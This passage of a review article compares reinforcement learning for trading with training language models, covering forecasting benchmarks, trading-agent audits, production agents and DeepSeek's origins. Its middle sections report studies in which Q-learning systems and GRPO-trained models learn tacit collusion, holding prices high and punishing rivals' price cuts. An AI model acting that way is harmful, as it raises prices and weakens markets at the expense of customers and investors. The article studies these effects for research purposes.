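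Later projects have changed where the questions and rewards come from. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent to search for evidence before it makes a forecast. All forecast dates and outcomes fall after the base model's release, so the model can't have memorized the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day and updates the model after the events happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) rewards agreement with the market price instead of the outcome. A price of 70 cents is a less noisy target than a single yes or no, but a model that matched the market price perfectly would have no advantage in trading. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened.

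Training on expert judgments instead of market outcomes removes most of the noise. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project of the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines. It covers six routine tasks, such as deciding whether an article matters to an investment professional or finding where the standard text in an email begins. The model learns to match an investor's label, which is available immediately and doesn't depend on the market.

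With simple instructions, five leading models from the first half of 2026 answered correctly about half the time. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to between 74% and 78%, still below the 80% that the investors wanted. Part of the improvement came from changing the question. For instance, the experts added a label for "relevant but uninteresting" news, such as a small company's share sale, which is relevant to finance but rarely interests an investor who studies whole economies.

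The developers then trained an open model on expert labels with CISPO, the variant of GRPO that keeps the gradient of rare tokens. The model also learned from stronger models' assessments of its own outputs. The developers report that it beat every leading model they tested at a fraction of the cost, but part of the data is private. The tasks measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors and don't test whether those investors' choice of reading leads to better investments.

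### Does more reasoning improve the trades?

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) kept the model, inputs and trading rules fixed and changed only how much the model reasoned. They tested small, inexpensive models from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families on 241 trading days in 2024. Each model scored 100 American shares using price data, news, or news with the companies' names and other identifying details removed. The portfolio bought the ten highest-scoring shares, shorted the ten lowest and held them for five days. Every trade cost 10 basis points.

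Extra reasoning brought no reliable gain across more than 800,000 predictions. Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with the lowest available setting for each model and type of input, and none of the nine comparisons established a gain above 0.25 basis points a day. Longer reasoning often changed the scores, but a changed score affects the portfolio only if it moves a share into or out of the top or bottom ten.

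They also repeated the predictions three times for 48 of the dates. For DeepSeek with anonymous news, low effort reduced the return by 9.0 basis points a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 16.2. For GPT and Gemini, the effect changed sign between repetitions with at least one kind of news, so a single run could have shown low effort either raising or reducing the return.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Narrowing the interval to ±0.25 basis points would take more than 200 years of daily returns at the noise level of the repeated DeepSeek test. The experiment also varied reasoning effort after training, so it doesn't test whether training on market rewards would help.

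*Quant-Arena* (2026) found a similar pattern when models designed trading strategies. Of 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, 13 made money and only one beat the market, returning 18.4% a year against the market's 17.1%. For six of the nine models, the highest reasoning effort did not give the best overall score.

A language model can also work alongside a conventional reinforcement learning system for trading. Xiao and colleagues describe systems that feed a language model's representations of text to a policy trained with PPO, and others in which the language model writes code for new trading signals. The language model could also write the reward function. This avoids a slow language model call for every trade, but it also makes it easy to produce hundreds of candidate strategies, and the best backtest among them is likely to look good by luck.

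### Costs, memory and short tests

Many papers on trading with language models have the same weaknesses as these experiments. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Henry Zhang, 2026) examined 91 of them, 75 of which included a trading test. Of those tests, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only 9% used costs estimated from market data. The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less.

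Memory is a problem that earlier trading policies didn't have. A language model trained on texts from 2025 may know which companies prospered in 2024, so a backtest on that year can measure recall instead of foresight. In 51 of the 75 papers, the test period was not known to come after the model's training data ended, and 50 of those papers had no adequate safeguard. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of agents trading around earnings reports and bad news, concludes that the agents' only advantage came from what they had memorized. Removing names from the news, as Chen and Wang did, makes recall harder, but a model may still recognize a famous event.

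Only five papers included trading costs, a safeguard against the model relying on memory, and a count of the versions tried. That count often showed how many times one version was run rather than how many different strategies were tested.

Zhang had predicted that papers that used shorter tests or left out trading costs would report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test the prediction. The audit therefore shows that the evidence for the strategies is weak, but it doesn't show that they fail.

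The audit also has limits. Language models extracted the information from the papers, though a program confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the text. A second round on 18 papers agreed with the original answers 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the item. The papers came from a curated collection, and Zhang sells research tools in this field.

### Six months of agents in use

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their own company ran between February and August 2026. Users chose settings such as risk and trading frequency and could add written instructions.

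In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, although users as a whole withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Each trade carried a deliberately high fee of 2.3%. Trading the whole balance 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved, so the losses are weak evidence of the agents' judgment.

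The second group traded contracts on cryptocurrencies and other assets from June, mostly in simulated accounts with live prices. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the traders made a profit overall. The group would have lost $148,000 by late July even without fees. The simulation ignored the effect of orders on prices, so real trading would probably have gone worse.

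The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions five times their own stake, regardless of how volatile the asset was. The share of positions that the exchange would have closed by force, because losses had used up most of the stake, rose from 0.7% in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the most volatile. Agents that calculated how far the price could move before this happened were no more cautious. A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, but not enough to make it profitable.

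A better general-purpose model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models 416 situations recorded from the second group and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the researchers presented the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. All three models' choices were about as good as random ones.

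None of these agents had been trained on market rewards, so their losses are not evidence against that kind of training. Barton and colleagues have since trained a model to imitate their agents' recorded decisions, which improved its score on an internal test. They plan to apply GRPO to the same records.

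## Which lessons from trading apply to language models?

DeepSeek, the company behind GRPO and R1, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with computer models. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces it to the fund's deep-learning research branch and says the fund had spent years buying graphics chips and building supercomputers to analyze financial data. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced plans to work on artificial general intelligence. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek began as an independent research group backed by the fund and led by the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek did not raise outside money until 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led that round himself.

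DeepSeek's founder and early funding came from a trading firm, but this doesn't show that the firm's trading methods led to R1. Whether lessons from trading apply to language models depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Where the two problems differ

| | Trading policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random weights | A pretrained model |
| Data | One market history | Fresh answers at any time, but a limited supply of checked questions |
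| Noise in the reward | High, since good decisions often lose money | Low with a checker, higher with a judge |
| Change in the environment | Markets shift and other traders adapt | None in mathematics, some in facts, software and users' needs |
| Cost of exploration | Real losses, or errors from a simulator | Mostly computing time |
| Effect on surroundings | Large orders move the price | None on a mathematics problem, possibly large for agents that deal with others |
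| Treatment of risk | Often part of the reward | Usually only the average counts |
| Means of control | Position limits and trading costs | Format rewards and KL penalties |

Measurements of trading returns are far noisier than measurements of a language model's accuracy. If a model solves a question half the time, the success rate measured from 1,000 sampled answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If a fund's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, an estimate of its average return from one year has a standard error of 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 1.6 points would take about 160 years of returns, even if the market never changed.

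High-Flyer's own results show that one good year proves little. Its funds gained 56.55% on average in 2025, but in July 2026 each of the nine products with published results lost more than 20%, according to Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). Much of the loss was not specific to High-Flyer. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026) reports that the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, fell almost 20% that month. It also reports that funds designed to beat another index, the CSI 500, were ahead of it by only 0.85 percentage points after seven months of 2026, compared with an average of 8.9 points over the previous eight years.

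Sampling more answers to one question gives a more precise success rate for that question, but not for others. Developers still need many different questions with reliable reference answers.

Language models also have a better starting point. A trading network with random weights makes useless trades at first, so it usually trains in a simulator. A pretrained language model already gives some good answers, which training can reinforce. This makes the original model worth staying close to, which is why a KL penalty is useful. But the model rarely tries answers that were unlikely to begin with, whereas a Q-learning system can choose actions at random.

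Position limits and trading costs work differently from the rewards and penalties used to train language models. A broker's software can block an order that exceeds a position limit, whatever the policy chooses, while format rewards and KL penalties only make some outputs more likely than others. The closest equivalents of a position limit are constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens, and restrictions on the files or accounts an agent can use. The market determines trading costs, but the developer has to choose a length penalty.

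### Trading systems that learn to hold back

A market reacts to large traders and to many small ones acting alike, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't react to an answer. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied several learning systems trading together in a version of the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. A few informed traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Large informed orders push the price toward the true value, which leaves less profit per unit. The informed traders would earn more in total if they all traded less, but each could then gain by trading more than the others.

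Dou and colleagues had Q-learning systems act as the informed traders, using two systems in the basic version, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The systems did not communicate, yet they earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise trading. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid. But the strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

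The extra profit had two possible causes. When there was little noise trading and many investors didn't react to new information, the systems learned to trade aggressively after an unusual price, which punished any trader that had taken more than its share. Otherwise, the systems didn't punish each other, and they held back because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

In an invented example of over-pruning, a bold order earns 5 or loses 3 with equal probability, so it earns 1 on average. A cautious order always earns 0.8. The learner has estimated both averages correctly, its step size is 0.1, and it ignores future profits. One loss lowers its estimate for the bold order to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so it switches to the cautious order. If it has stopped making random choices, it never discovers that the bold order is better on average. A lucky gain does no lasting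 harm, because the learner keeps placing bold orders and later results correct the estimate. When all the traders become cautious this way, their orders move the price less and they earn more.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. This is mainly an objection to the word, since other investors can be worse off either way. But the cause matters for the remedy, because better learning methods could remove over-pruning but might make a system better at punishing its rivals.

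Some evidence also comes from real markets, though for petrol rather than shares. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose gradually, over a couple of years, after pricing algorithms became widespread. The paper also explains why Q-learning systems are slow to learn collusion. While their rivals are still choosing prices at random, those rivals don't punish price cuts, so the systems have no reason to avoid them.

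### Q-learning and GRPO in the same markets

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put Q-learning systems and language models trained with GRPO into the same two games. One was a Kyle market with two informed traders. The other was a pricing game in which two firms set prices each period and the cheaper one gets more customers. Earlier researchers had reported collusion in the pricing game, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reported it among untrained language models. With a cost of 1, the competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes joint profit, is about 1.92.

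Tran and Yu tested directly whether firms were enforcing a cartel, because high profits can't show this. They copied a game in progress and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period. If both firms were charging 1.81, for example, one might be made to charge 1.63. Both versions of the game then continued with the same random numbers, so any difference in the other firm's later prices was a response to the cut. A firm that cares only about its current profit also matches part of a cut, about 40% at competitive prices. Tran and Yu therefore counted a cartel as enforced only if the response was larger than such a firm's and the cut lost money for the firm that made it.

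In the pricing game, the Q-learning systems kept prices high by responding to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable. In the trading game, they moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel, but they didn't respond when one of them was forced to trade more, and the extra trading was profitable. Systems trained to ignore future profits, which punishment could not deter, restricted their trading even more. The effect disappeared when Tran and Yu updated the estimates for all possible orders, including those the system had not placed, which confirms that over-pruning was the cause.

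Most of the trained language models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. They learned the pricing game against three kinds of rival: a copy of themselves, a program that always repeated the model's last price, and a cheating program that charged the monopoly price about half the time and otherwise undercut it by 10% to 25%. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with its own copy. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with profits and gains as multiples of one period's competitive profit.

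| Trained against | Profit per period | Share of a 10% cut that the copy followed | Gain from the cut over nine periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.05 | 0% | −0.08 |
| A program that repeated its last price | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| A program that cheated | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The model that was trained against a copy of itself learned to add 0.50 to its cost and ignored the other firm. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

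The other two models both charged 2.00 and earned almost identical profits. One had trained against a rival that repeated its prices, so it had learned that undercutting would hurt it later. It kept its price high but did nothing when its copy undercut it. The other had trained against the cheater and had learned to match price cuts because matching won back customers, so two copies of it punished each other's cuts. Neither model normally undercut its copy, so a record of ordinary play could not distinguish them.

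The punishment was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. It also appeared in only four of nine training runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 14% to 79%.

The trading game shows even more clearly that judging behavior by profits can be misleading. A model trained against a copy of itself learned to place orders exactly equal to the asset value stated in its prompt. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. But the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader.

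No language model learned the best response to the cheating program without help. If a firm answered a price cut with a much lower price, starting a price war, the program stopped cheating for ten periods. Early in a game, this would have earned more than matching the cut, by about one period's competitive profit. The models tried it only 5 to 23 times in each of the nine main runs, out of about 40,000 chances. Q-learning systems, which explored at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. When their experience was closer to the language models', only one in 50 found it.

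Tran and Yu then took the language model's responses to price cuts, replaced one in ten with a price war, and trained on the result. All four models learned to start price wars, but three did so only in situations like those in training. As in the studies of mathematics, GRPO mostly reinforced what the model already tried.

One set of runs also shows why output format needs its own reward. The training had no KL penalty, and a small Llama model began writing bare numbers instead of the required JSON. The market program couldn't read these answers, so it kept the firm's last price. In two of five runs, nearly every answer became unreadable and learning stopped. Llama learned normally once unreadable answers earned no profit.

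These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, trained for a few hundred steps, so larger models might learn other strategies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fully matched price cuts without training in the game, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

### Counting every attempt

Trading researchers have learned to report every configuration they try, because the best result of many is partly due to luck. The same applies to language models. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 30 questions each, and every version has a true accuracy of 50%. If the results are independent, the best version would score about 67% on average, or about 53% with 1,000 questions each.

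Tran and Yu's experiment shows the same risk on a small scale. The first three models trained against the cheating program all enforced high prices. If Tran and Yu had stopped there, they would have found this behavior in three out of three models instead of four out of nine.

Picking the best of many versions inflates its measured performance, but this is easier to fix for language models than for trading strategies. Traders have to correct the result statistically, using the deflated Sharpe ratio, because they can't rerun the past. A developer can test the winning model on new questions and retrain it with different seeds. This advantage disappears only if the new questions are too expensive to write or check.

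### Testing on later data

Testing a trading policy on later data shows whether it fitted chance patterns in past data and whether it still works after the market has changed. Algebra doesn't change, so a mathematics test only has to be new to the model, and a later date is useful mainly because it rules out contamination. For questions about current events or software, the world may also have changed, so both reasons for testing on later data apply. They apply most obviously to language models that trade, but in the audit of 91 papers, most of the trading tests might have overlapped with the model's training data.

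Later data may still leave out the situations that matter. One of Tran and Yu's nine models behaved like the others during training, but when paired with a copy of itself in the main test, it entered a price war in which both cut prices below cost. Tran and Yu could not have predicted this from more data from the training game. Developers can create unusual situations on purpose, as was done with the forced price cuts. For example, they can remove a necessary fact from a question or add a false suggestion.

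### Rewarding more than the average

Trading rewards often include a penalty for risk, but such a penalty adds little when a language model's answer to a single question scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). When p is above 50%, the model can reduce this variance only by being right more often, which ordinary training already rewards.

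Risk matters more when some errors are worse than others. Suppose one model's answers always score 6, while another's score 8 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. Ordinary training would favor the second model, whose average is 7. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst results, such as the worst 10%, and would favor the first model, which gets 6 while the second gets −2. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using CVaR in RLHF by maximizing the average score of the worst answers to each prompt. Buehler and colleagues used the same measure for hedging, where a strong focus on extreme losses increased the average error. Training on the worst 10% also makes updates noisier because the model learns from fewer of the samples.

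With right-or-wrong rewards, risk can also mean uneven performance across questions. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, while another is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. On its worst fifth of questions, the first model gets 80% and the second gets 0%. But if each model tries a randomly chosen question several times, the second is more likely to be right every time, so a developer has to decide which risk to reduce before adding a penalty for it to the reward.

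*RiskPO* (2025) replaces the average reward with a risk-averse objective in training where answers are checked. It reports that this keeps the model from settling on a few answers too early and helps it solve a wider range of problems. These are gains in exploration, so they don't show that the model's worst answers become safer.

### When a simulator is good enough

A trading simulator can be wrong about how other traders would react, so a good score in simulation is weak evidence of profit in a real market. The same problem arises when language models train with simulated customers or a judge that stands in for human readers. Small details of the training environment can also determine what a model learns. When Tran and Yu added a line with a reference price of 1.34 to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained models charged that price at least 90% of the time instead of the price they had learned.

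The comparison with trading fails when passing the check is the real task. A formal proof that passes a sound proof checker is also correct outside training, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Programming falls in between, because tests run the actual program but may be incomplete.

Even an accurate test of one model can miss what happens when many people use it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well even when individual traders perform poorly, if their errors are independent, but that agents running the same model may make the same errors. If 100 independent traders each have a 10% chance of misreading a report, about ten will trade on the mistake. If they all run the same model and always make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but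 only the second market risks everyone selling at once.
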